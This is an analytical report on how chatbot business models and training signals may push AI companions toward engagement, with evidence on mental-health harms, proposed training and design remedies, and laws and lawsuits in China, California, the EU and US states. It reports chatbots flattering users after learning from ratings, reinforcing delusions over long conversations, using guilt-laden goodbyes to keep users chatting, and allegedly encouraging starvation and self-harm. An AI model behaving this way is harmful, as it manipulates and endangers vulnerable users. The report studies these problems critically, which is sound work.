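ChatGPT makes money from both subscriptions and advertisements. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in the free version and in Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by late October the advertisements had reached 89 countries but still did not appear in the more expensive subscriptions.

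OpenAI's incentives depend on whether advertisers pay per view or per click, both of which are options according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI earns money from every extra answer with an advertisement under it if advertisers pay per view. If they pay per click, it earns more from a question about which tent to buy than from an evening spent comforting a user.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads will not influence answers and that the company does not optimise for time spent. It also says ads can't appear near sensitive topics, including mental health. If OpenAI keeps to this, a long conversation about a user's depression will cost it money and earn nothing from advertisers. That would remove one incentive to prolong conversations where people may be most vulnerable, at least among users who don't pay.

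These are promises about the company's own conduct, and outsiders can't easily check them. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warns that companies could quietly optimise trusted sources of information for profit. It suggests regular independent audits and a strict separation between the teams working on advertising and those working on the model's behaviour.

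OpenAI's advertising income per user was still small in August 2026. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reported advertising income at a rate of $1 billion a year and more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users, or at most about $1 per user per year. Users who see advertisements bring in more than this average, which also includes people with ad-free subscriptions and people in countries where advertising had not yet begun. At Character.AI's estimated cost of 1 cent an hour, $1 would pay for 100 hours of conversation a year, or about two hours a week, though ChatGPT's models may well cost more to run.

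According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, free users can also turn off ads if they accept fewer free messages a day. This suggests that OpenAI still treats free messages as an expense for advertising to cover. More use could become profitable if advertising income grows faster than computing costs. OpenAI is expanding its advertising business ahead of a possible public offering.

Companion apps differ more in how they charge. The apps that Rauh and colleagues audited sold subscriptions, and some also sold virtual currency. HiWaifu showed a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat. If advertisers pay for each showing, the company has a reason to get people to open many chats, but not to make each one longer. When the user closed a chat, the app suggested similar characters to talk to.

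Candy.AI offers limited chat and sells tokens for custom videos and other adult material. Its extra income comes from these sales, so conversation is useful to the company mainly if it leads users to buy. Tolan charges between $10 and more than $200 a month. If the higher prices buy more use, its heaviest users may be profitable rather than a burden.

"No limits" is an overstatement, since sleep, boredom, competition and computing bills still apply. The fourth premise would be more accurate if it said that a machine can give a person another hour of individual attention at very low cost. This version also explains why some companies will encourage long conversations and others will cut them short, since even an hour that costs a cent loses money if it earns less. Character.AI's August revenue would have covered its average computing bill if that bill had been a third lower.

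## Who is harmed and how much

In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on average wellbeing. But serious harm to a few people would barely change an average over thousands, so the trial doesn't show how many people, if any, were seriously harmed.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a chatbot lowers the wellbeing of one person in every 1,000 by three standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to roughly the bottom 0.1 percent, and has no effect on the rest. Average wellbeing then falls by only 0.003 standard deviations. The trial could only rule out average effects larger than about 0.1 standard deviations, more than 30 times that drop. Among one billion weekly users, about as many as ChatGPT has, the same rate of harm would affect one million people.

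If an AI system caused severe crises in 1 in 1,000 people, a trial of 2,028 people would include about two such cases on average, and would have a 13 percent chance of including none. Even if two occurred, the researchers couldn't distinguish them from crises with other causes. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in severe crises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, they would need about 23,500 people in each of two groups.

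Averages are especially uninformative if a chatbot treats a few users differently from the rest, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did. Averages can obscure large benefits to a few people just as easily as large harms. The 0.1 percent figure is only an assumption, and finding the real number requires counting cases.

### Counting people in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users had conversations in a given week that indicated heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. The same share had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If those rates still held with one billion weekly users, they would amount to 1.5 million people for emotional attachment,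 1.5 million for suicidal planning or intent, and 700,000 for psychosis or mania.

Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) report in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that OpenAI's own automatic classifiers produced these figures and that nobody outside the company has verified them. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80 percent. Those experts helped improve the chatbot's replies, which is different from auditing the number of users in crisis.

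OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and rarity alone can distort an estimate. If one million of a billion users were in crisis, and a classifier caught 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of everyone else, it would flag 900,000 people correctly and 999,000 wrongly. The company would then report a rate of 0.19 percent, nearly twice the true rate of 0.1 percent. A classifier could also undercount, because people don't always state their intentions explicitly.

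The reported rate also depends on the unit. Sharma and colleagues reported severe cases as a share of conversations with Claude, whereas OpenAI reported a share of users. If someone has 50 conversations in a week and one is alarming, that person counts as an affected user, but only one of the 50 conversations counts as affected.

Neither set of figures shows how many people chatbots have harmed. Among a billion people, some would be suicidal in any given week even without ChatGPT, and they may turn to it because nobody else is awake. To estimate harm, researchers would have to know how the same people would have fared without ChatGPT.

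Newsmax's *Study* (2026) describes research that used medical records rather than a developer's classifier. Among nearly 54,000 Danish patients with mental illness, the research found dozens who had suffered harmful consequences from using a chatbot. In some cases the chatbot had reinforced delusions or mania, and in others it had helped patients with eating disorders count calories. Even 50 cases would be fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. But the count includes only cases that clinicians recorded, and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the senior researcher, thinks far more went undetected. He also said it is difficult to prove that chatbots caused the harm.

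### What the October 2026 reports rest on

*The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2 October 2026) reported on new research linking extensive chatbot use to "severe negative outcomes", including addiction-like attachment and self-harm. The full headline made the stronger claim that the chatbots "appear to be causing serious psychological harms".

The report is based on *Tool or Companion?*, a paper by Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) published in *JMIR Mental Health* on 10 September. The paper synthesises earlier literature and contains no new data on patients or users, so it can't show that chatbots cause these outcomes unless the studies it cites do. It cites three works for its list of severe outcomes. One is the research on how AI companions respond to goodbyes, which did not test whether anyone became ill.

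Maurich Novelli and colleagues write that the risk is that AI amplifies vulnerabilities people already have, not that it directly causes mental illness. They propose that when a chatbot validates a user, the user comes to rely on it more and returns holding the same beliefs more firmly. They also distinguish the parts of this account that have direct support from those that remain hypotheses, such as the idea that long use of an undemanding chatbot makes human company feel like harder work.

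The wider literature has similar gaps. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on possible harms, 36 of them about dependence. Nineteen of those 36 measured use and symptoms at a single point in time, so they couldn't show whether the use or the symptoms came first. Only one of the 36 followed people over time, and only one was an experiment. The experiment was the trial by MIT and OpenAI, in which people chose how much to use the chatbot.

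The one study that followed people over time surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression at the first survey predicted dependence on a chatbot at the second, but early dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This suggests that distressed teenagers turn to chatbots to escape, and counts against the idea that chatbots caused their distress. But with only two surveys, the study could have missed harm that passes quickly or takes years to develop.

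### Coaches, guardians and romantic partners

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) used people's own reports to examine which kinds of companion are associated with which problems. The researchers collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. They used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions between a person and a chatbot and assign the chatbot one of ten roles in each. The chatbot acted as a friend in 36 percent of the interactions, a romantic partner in 31 percent and a coach in 13 percent.

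The language model also looked for six signs of behavioural addiction, adapted from a framework by the psychologist Mark Griffiths:

- The chatbot dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour.
- The person uses it to manage their mood.
- Their use escalates.
- They become distressed without it.
- It disrupts their relationships, work or goals.
- They try to quit and fail.

Managing one's mood was the most common sign overall, and it appeared in 38 percent of interactions with romantic partners. The study found disruption to people's lives more often with coaches (25 percent) and with guardians, which protect the user or warn them about risks (19 percent), than with romantic partners. Friends followed at 17 percent.

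Useful advice may be harder to give up than affection, or people may feel less need to limit something that seems good for them. But people also look for a coach when their work or relationships are already going badly, and then discuss those problems with it. A post about an AI coach would therefore often mention a disrupted life even if the chatbot hadn't caused the disruption. The study can't separate these explanations. Despite the result, Agarwal and colleagues give romantic companions as their example of a high-risk role that needs stricter rules.

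The percentages describe interactions in Reddit posts, so they don't mean that a quarter of people with an AI coach have disrupted lives. People choose whether to post, and those with dramatic experiences have more to write about. From the largest community, the researchers sampled only posts that were popular with other members. The 8,207 interactions came from at most 3.3 percent of the posts collected.

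The signs are also inferences from short texts. When human annotators checked a sample of 40 interactions, the language model's labels for the signs were 80 percent accurate. An error rate of one in five is large compared with the highest figure for disruption, which is one in four.

### Is it an addiction?

In one interaction, a user sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was left blushing and distracted at work. Agarwal and colleagues count this as two signs of addiction, though many people would call it flirting.

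Researchers who take the idea of addiction seriously have stronger cases than this. Neuroscience News describes a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared they were. Some couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, or reported damage to their work, studies or relationships. Only about 7 percent of the posts involved sexual or romantic fulfilment, and one of the three main patterns was an endless loop of questions and answers. A review by Diel and colleagues includes a separate study of teenagers' posts about Character.AI, in which users described losing sleep, falling behind at school and relapsing after quitting.

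In these accounts, people describe craving, loss of control and continued use despite harm, as people with gambling problems do. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* therefore proposes behavioural addiction as a framework for understanding heavy chatbot use, though it notes that there is little evidence on psychosis. But a study that selects people because they call themselves addicted can't show how common addiction is.

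Other researchers worry about treating heavy use as an illness. Diel and colleagues note that many questionnaires on chatbot dependence adapt older ones about smartphones or social media. Some also combine emotional and practical reliance, so a programmer who uses a chatbot all day may score as dependent. In one survey of 1,000 users, 76 percent showed light to moderate dependence, about 500 times the share of ChatGPT users whom OpenAI flagged for heightened attachment in a week. The two figures measure different things in different groups, but a gap this large shows how much an estimate depends on the definition.

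Distress at losing a chatbot is also ambiguous, since it could be withdrawal or grief. De Freitas reviews a study in which Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they were asked about, but less than losing a beloved pet. Few people would treat grief for a pet as a sign of addiction.

People may overestimate their own addiction, because "I'm addicted" is a common way of saying "I use this a lot." A clinical interviewer could test this by asking what happened when the person tried to stop. Diel and colleagues found that nobody had yet checked the questionnaires against clinical descriptions or other people's assessments, so researchers don't know whether users overestimate the problem, or by how much. Researchers could also measure loss of control without using the word "addicted", by offering people limits on their use and recording the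 effect, as Allcott's team did for social media.

Much of the dispute is about when heavy use counts as a disorder. A person who stays up until 3 a.m. with a chatbot, fails an exam and does the same the next night is worse off with or without a diagnosis. The diagnosis matters more for treatment, because a clinician would treat a compulsion differently from a depression that the person is using the chatbot to escape.

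### Benefits under the same scrutiny

Some users credit companions with saving their lives. De Freitas cites a study in which 3 percent of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from committing suicide. This is 20 times the share of ChatGPT users whom OpenAI flagged for possible suicidal planning, but the comparison is no fairer than the one with dependence, because Replika attracts people who want emotional support and the 3 percent relies on users' own judgement of what would otherwise have happened. Readers who discount Reddit posts about addiction because they are self-reports should discount this figure too.

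Feedback from satisfied users has similar weaknesses. *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close* (Welstead, 2025) describes a University of Sussex analysis of feedback from 4,000 users of a mental health app. Users reported improved wellbeing when they developed emotional intimacy with the chatbot. The intimacy may have helped them, but people who were already getting better might also have grown fonder of the app.

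Other studies, including the experiments in which companions briefly relieved loneliness, have stronger designs. De Freitas reviews a six-week study of college students in which those assigned a wellness companion had better emotional and general wellbeing at the end than those without the app, and felt more connected to their university. The comparison group received nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from taking part in a programme that students expected to help. Maurich Novelli and colleagues cite a national randomised trial in which a chatbot fine-tuned by experts reduced depression, anxiety and the risk of eating disorders.

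The last two results concern products built to improve wellbeing. They show that talking with a machine can help people, but they provide little evidence about a companion trained to keep people talking.

Findings on loneliness also differ depending on how researchers collect the evidence. Diel and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 21 papers in which people who used chatbots more tended to be lonelier, and the association was bidirectional. This is compatible with the experiments, since lonely people may seek out chatbots and feel better for an evening, yet remain lonelier than people who never needed one.

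A single measure of wellbeing can also miss a trade-off. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research suggesting that companions with simulated emotional intelligence can improve users' mental health while harming their offline relationships. Both effects were stronger when people used the chatbot through augmented reality, which places a digital character in the user's surroundings, than when they used basic text. If this finding holds up, a survey would need to measure both mood and offline relationships to detect the trade-off.

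Studies of benefit tend to have better designs than studies of severe harm, partly because researchers can ethically assign lonely students to an app that might help them but not psychotic patients to one that might make them worse. Diel and colleagues excluded papers focused on benefits from their review, and they warn against reading it as evidence that the risks outweigh the benefits.

### Who seems most exposed

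In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers cited by De Freitas, 72 percent had tried an AI companion and 13 percent used one daily. A third had chosen one over a person to discuss something important or serious. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) relays an NPR interview with Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state. Roughly two to four children in every classroom, or 8 to 16 percent of a class of 25, said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. This preference may reflect existing trouble with other children as much as any effect of the chatbot.

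News reports provide the most alarming evidence about young people. Chung and colleagues (2026) reviewed media coverage and found that it concentrated on severe outcomes, particularly suicides among the young. According to *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, the review covered 36 cases, mostly of males, and adolescents accounted for a disproportionate share of the severe ones. Many of the people had used a chatbot daily or for several hours a day, though some got worse within 48 hours. The cases can't show that minors face a higher risk per user, because journalists and lawyers are more likely to pursue a teenager's death than an adult's gradual withdrawal from friends. The reviewers also say that media reports cannot establish cause.

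There is more evidence about isolated people, but it is mostly correlational. Many studies in the review by Diel and colleagues associate dependence with loneliness, social anxiety or depression. Among Danish high school students, those who used chatbots for social support were lonelier than those who used them only for tasks or not at all, and they often started conversations because they felt lonely or low. Isolation is therefore a good predictor of who will rely on a chatbot, but this evidence doesn't show that isolated people suffer more from the same amount of use. They may also have the most to gain.

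People with obsessive compulsive disorder or severe anxiety may be vulnerable because they often ask others to confirm that they are safe or healthy. Each answer briefly relieves the fear, which rewards the asking, and the fear returns stronger. PsyPost describes an article arguing that friends and relatives eventually lose patience or refuse to answer, whereas a chatbot will keep answering. This is one of the clearest cases in which human limits might protect someone, but the argument is based on how the disorder works rather than on measured effects of chatbots.

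Concern about delusions is strong, though there is little direct evidence. *Technological folie à deux* argues that people may face greater risk if their condition isolates them or affects how they revise beliefs or test them against reality. Diel and colleagues found only seven papers on "AI psychosis", a popular term for delusions that develop or worsen during chatbot use. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users. In that test, the chatbots reinforced delusions to varying degrees, and more readily when the user only hinted at them.

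Maurich Novelli and colleagues describe a more recent study of real chat logs from people who had experienced delusional thinking while using chatbots. Users had a strong but short-lived influence on the chatbot's replies, while the chatbot's influence on users lasted longer. Over long conversations, the main cause of escalation was the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with what it had already written, so once it had endorsed a delusion, it kept endorsing it. Because the researchers chose people who had become delusional, the logs can show how delusions grow in conversation, but not how often this happens or whether these people would have become delusional anyway.

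Some clinicians see a similar pattern in their patients. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that a minority of users drift over days or weeks toward delusions or a suicidal crisis, sometimes after losing sleep and withdrawing from other people. A safety test that scores one reply at a time would miss this gradual change because each reply may look harmless on its own.

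## What could weaken the effect in training, design and law

A remedy that makes any of the four premises false would weaken the argument. Nobody can stop people from learning from reward, although an auditor could check how a product schedules its rewards. The other three premises depend on choices that companies and lawmakers can change. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from simulations and social media.

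### Changing what the system learns from

A thumbs up records how a user felt about a reply when it arrived. A company could instead ask two or three weeks later whether the advice had been good, and train on that answer. In the earlier example of a weak business plan, 75 people in 100 approved of a flattering reply and 60 approved of a frank one. If, within three weeks, 25 of those who approved of the flattering reply lost money and changed their minds, and 5 of those who resented the frank reply came to appreciate it, approval would be 50 for the flattering reply and 65 for the frank one.

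| | Flattering reply | Frank reply |
|---|---|---|
| Approve at once | 75 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Approve three weeks later | 50 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Approve three weeks later, if the 25 who regret it have left | 50 of 75 (67%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |

The delay reverses the result only if the company can still reach the people who were disappointed. If they have left and the company surveys only its remaining users, flattery again does slightly better.

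Delayed judgements are also harder to collect. Most people ignore surveys, and those who answer may have had dozens of other conversations in the meantime, so it is hard to tell which reply helped or hurt. A company would need about 9,000 answers per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point difference in approval between two versions of a chatbot. If one person in 20 answers, it would have to ask about 180,000 people per version. A large company could do this before a release, but could not easily score individual replies this way.

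Waiting also helps only when people find out the advice was bad. Once Bob had been converted to conspiracy theories, he would approve of them after any delay.

The Twitter study by Milli and colleagues offers some evidence from real users. The researchers also ranked tweets by whether readers said they wanted more like them. The tweets this ranking selected expressed less anger and less hostility toward political opponents, though it may also have shown people more of their own side's views. The result supports asking people what they want, but it doesn't test the delay, because readers gave these judgements within minutes.

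Giving less weight to thumbs up is simpler. In Meta's trial, the version that gave less weight to predicted hearts lost less helpfulness. But flattery can also enter through other signals. When Zhang and colleagues replaced users' feelings with a general quality rating, most of the increase in undeserved validation remained.

A company that ignores user ratings loses useful information, because people often give a thumbs down when the system makes a mistake. It could use only the thumbs down, but people also give those to unwelcome truths, as the simulated users did when the booking tool failed. It would also have to avoid using usage figures to choose which version to release, or that choice could bring back the push for engagement that it had left out of training.

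The most ambitious remedy penalises the system for changing what people want:

training signal = engagement − λ × change in preferences

The weight λ sets how heavily training penalises a change in a user's preferences. Suppose one chatbot gets 5 messages a day from a user without changing their preferences, and another gets 6 but changes those preferences by 2 units. Without a penalty, training favours the second chatbot, but once λ exceeds 0.5 it favours the first.

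Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated a recommender system and added users' initial tastes, and their likely tastes under random recommendations, to its training signal. This reduced engagement by about 30 percent but served the simulated users far better.

For a chatbot, the harder problem is deciding which changes to penalise. A good French tutor may turn someone who wanted to pass an exam into someone who loves French novels, and a simple penalty would apply to this change as well as to Bob's conversion. The simulation used random recommendations as a neutral comparison, but random replies couldn't serve that purpose for a chatbot because they wouldn't form a conversation. In their theoretical work, Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of handling changing preferences. Each either left the system with some incentive to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious.

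### Weakening the habit

Break reminders are already common. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes reminders for teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use on Facebook and Instagram, while the interval for minors using companion chatbots in California is three hours. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became sadder about losing a chatbot while using it for only five to ten minutes a day, too little to trigger any of these reminders.

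There is little direct evidence that reminders reduce later chatbot use or improve wellbeing. In the closest comparable experiment, by Allcott's team, people who could set their own daily limits used social media less. But a limit is stronger than a reminder, and knowing that their use was habit-forming had little effect on those people.

A neutral goodbye is easier to justify, because a user who says "Good night" and gets "Good night" back loses nothing they asked for. The company may lose some messages that evening, but guilt and pressure can also drive people away. The simulated goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues used could serve as an inexpensive compliance test. Nobody has shown that neutral goodbyes improve users' wellbeing over several months.

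The trial by Kirk and colleagues provides better evidence about less relationship-seeking defaults. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. If that result held for a million users, giving them the relationship-avoiding kind would prevent about 43,000 such cases. The change might not make users happier, because average wellbeing was the same with either kind, and they would find the chatbot less appealing, though mainly at first. Attachment peaked when relationship-seeking was at about half strength, so a company that only partly reduced it in a strongly relationship-seeking chatbot might increase attachment.

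### Restoring limits

A cap on time or messages gives users a stopping point, but it can also cut off help during a crisis or while a student is studying the night before an exam. A cap on companion chat alone would let the student continue, if the company could distinguish companion chat from study help.

Caps also work poorly when each company applies its own. Someone with a two-hour limit on each of three companion apps can still chat for six hours. Meta's limit counts Facebook and Instagram together, but the company warns that teenagers who reach it will move to another app. The warning is plausible, though Meta has a commercial interest in making it because it wants its rivals to adopt the same limits.

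A company can also sell exemptions from its own caps, as some companion apps do when free messages run out. A cap protects people better if the company can't profit from lifting it. Under Meta's agreement, a teenager needs a parent's permission to turn off the daily limit.

A company could deliberately delay a chatbot's replies. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI write at about the length and speed of human debaters, it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had been coached. That result concerns persuasion, and shorter replies may explain much of it. A delay would also annoy people who use chatbots for work. A fixed delay seems safer than a variable one, which would make the reward less predictable.

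### China's rules on dependence

China has gone further than other major jurisdictions in regulating emotional dependence on AI. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese policy discussions often cited the American lawsuits against Character.AI, and an influential safety framework had already listed addiction to human-like AI as a risk. Five government agencies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, said the rules aim to curb emotional dependency on companion bots.

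The rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and education, among others, unless these involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out several provisions that bear on the argument:

- Providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships.
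- They may not design services to replace real social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation.
- They may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors.
- They may not train models on sensitive personal information from conversations without separate consent, unless another law allows it.

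The ban on obstructing a user who wants to leave would cover many of the farewell appeals that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, and compliance is easy to test. The ban on excessive catering is vaguer. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, links catering, dependence and damaged relationships, which suggests that a violation might require all three. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) puts "or" before the damage to relationships, which would make the ban much broader.

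The two law firms also read the reminder rule differently. Latham & Watkins says the two-hour reminder applies to users who show signs of excessive dependence. In City-Yuwa's translation, those users must see a prominent notice that they are talking to an AI, and everyone gets a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

The fines are small, reaching 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in serious cases and twice that if a violation harms someone's life or health. Character.AI spent the equivalent of the higher fine, about $30,000, on computing about every three hours in 2026. The authorities can also order a company to stop the service, which would matter far more to a large company.

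董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for unclear definitions and for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups. They would also consider mental condition. Loneliness and social anxiety predict dependence in many studies, so a rule that protects people mainly by age will miss many of the adults most likely to become dependent. The rules are also too new to know whether they reduce dependence.

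### California and the European Union

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure and crisis safeguards. Companies that offer companion chatbots must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

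An early version of the bill would have addressed this problem much more directly, by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the law. Even that requirement might not have covered flattery, because constant praise is predictable.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social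 or economic situation.

The Act covers techniques that either aim to distort people's behaviour or have that effect, so a regulator may not need to prove that a company meant to harm anyone. A chatbot that learned to flatter from user ratings could still fall outside the ban if a court decided that the flattery was neither purposeful nor deceptive. The harm requirement is also demanding. Keeping a user chatting for ten more minutes after a goodbye would hardly meet it, though doing so repeatedly for months might. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

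### What the American states allege

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that OpenAI falsely claimed ChatGPT was safe. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to increase engagement and build dependence.

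Arizona's lawsuit against OpenAI puts more emphasis on compulsive use. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*, the state alleges that OpenAI concealed features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" and that the design draws people in, including minors, to maximise their time on it. OpenAI has admitted that an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, but says it doesn't optimise for time spent. Documents and testimony from the case could help settle whether it does.

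OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted policies for the whole industry. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT deals with young users.

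No court appears to have ruled on the claims by early December, when *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) discussed the suits. The states may also win without proving that OpenAI trained ChatGPT for compulsive use. If OpenAI told parents the product was safe while knowing it wasn't, the reason it was unsafe may not matter much.

Private plaintiffs allege exploitation more directly. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of them, says ChatGPT's design exploited users' vulnerabilities to create dependency. One of its cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after about three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. No court has tested these claims. The lawyers expect the case to join similar suits that a San Francisco court is handling together.

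Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that its products put "engagement over child wellbeing". In October the state released the complaint without the earlier redactions. NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"* reports that one chatbot called a user "ugly as hell" and suggested starving for a week or two. Another allegedly encouraged a user who was thinking of cutting themselves. If these chats are genuine, they show dangerous failures, but an insult is an odd example of holding someone's attention through reward.

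The circumstances of the chats are unclear. Character.AI didn't immediately comment on the new filing, but has said it prioritises users' safety. Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology, said it had no part in developing the products. In early 2026, both companies settled several lawsuits brought by families, so those cases produced no verdict on whether the design had caused the deaths and injuries.

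Voluntary restrictions may not survive a company's sale, as Character.AI's bankruptcy illustrates. The company had stopped users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots, according to dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026). Two days after it filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general warned the court that a buyer could reverse such restrictions and reserved the right to challenge any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The court approved bidding procedures on 4 November, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

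### The Meta settlement

The states' closest model is their agreement with Meta over Facebook and Instagram. They had accused Meta of designing the apps to be addictive to children and hiding the risks, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta settled with 52 attorneys general on 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a trial in California. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement does not establish that the apps were addictive. It also does not bind any court hearing a case about chatbots.

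Several terms affect rewards and stopping points. By default, Meta must hide like counts for users under 18, block their access from midnight to 6 a.m. and limit their use to two hours a day. Teenagers will also be able to turn off autoplay and choose a feed without personalised recommendations. Experiments by Lindström and colleagues suggest that likes make people post somewhat sooner. Hiding the counts could therefore weaken one reward, though people can still see who responded in other ways.

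*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jennifer King of Stanford University, who points out that the agreement doesn't address infinite scroll. Its time limits don't apply to direct messages, so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. A similar exception for chatbots would make little sense, because conversation is the main thing they offer.

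To address competition, the deal cuts Meta's default limit from two hours to one if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar restrictions. About $5 billion of Meta's payments also depend on what its rivals do. Meta gives the total as about $18 billion over ten years, while Bansal and Hendrix report up to $17.1 billion.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The public may never see the reports, since the states will apparently have to keep them confidential. A similar auditor at a chatbot company could examine training signals and why the company released one version rather than another, which outsiders learn about mainly from leaks and company statements.

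### Free speech

The US Constitution limits the government's power to control what people and companies say. Courts would probably be suspicious of a law that banned a chatbot from calling a business plan brilliant, because it would restrict particular words. Rules about time limits or easy exits raise fewer problems because they apply whatever the chatbot says. A required reminder falls somewhere in between, since it makes the company deliver a message.

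Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, at an early stage of a lawsuit, that Character.AI's output was speech. The mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III had brought the suit after his suicide, and it later ended in a settlement. Even if a chatbot's words have no speaker, people may still have a right to read them.

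In 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law on addictive social media feeds for minors stand, but blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default because it singled out particular content. Meta later agreed to hide like counts as part of a settlement, so settlements can include remedies that a legislature might not be able to impose.

China's rules illustrate the danger critics see in such laws. The article that bans inducing dependence also bans content that violates "socialist core values". Providers must identify users in emotional distress and, in life-threatening situations, contact a guardian or emergency contact. This might save lives, but it requires companies to monitor very private conversations.

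### Paternalism

Adults may choose to spend their evenings with a chatbot, and the evidence doesn't show that most of them are worse off for it. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the laws of New York and California with China's draft rules. In 辛's reading, the American laws let users decide how close they get to a chatbot and intervene mainly over suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their wider social relationships.

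In the experiment by Allcott's team, people reduced their use when they were free to choose their own limits, which suggests that some wanted help in stopping. A chatbot could ask new users how long they want to spend on it and keep to that limit unless they change it the next day. Users would still make the decision, but not in the middle of a conversation. This wouldn't help people who never wanted a limit.

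Rules that protect children are easier to defend, since most people already accept limits on what companies may sell to children. But companies need to know which users are children to follow these rules. Age checks collect personal information from adults too, and mistakes can lock adults out or let children through.

### Proving what a reply was for

Suppose a user says goodnight and a companion chatbot replies, "Before you go, how did the interview end?" A kind friend might ask the same thing. The question may come from novels the model was trained on, from its instructions, or from training that favoured longer chats, and no one can tell which from the wording alone.

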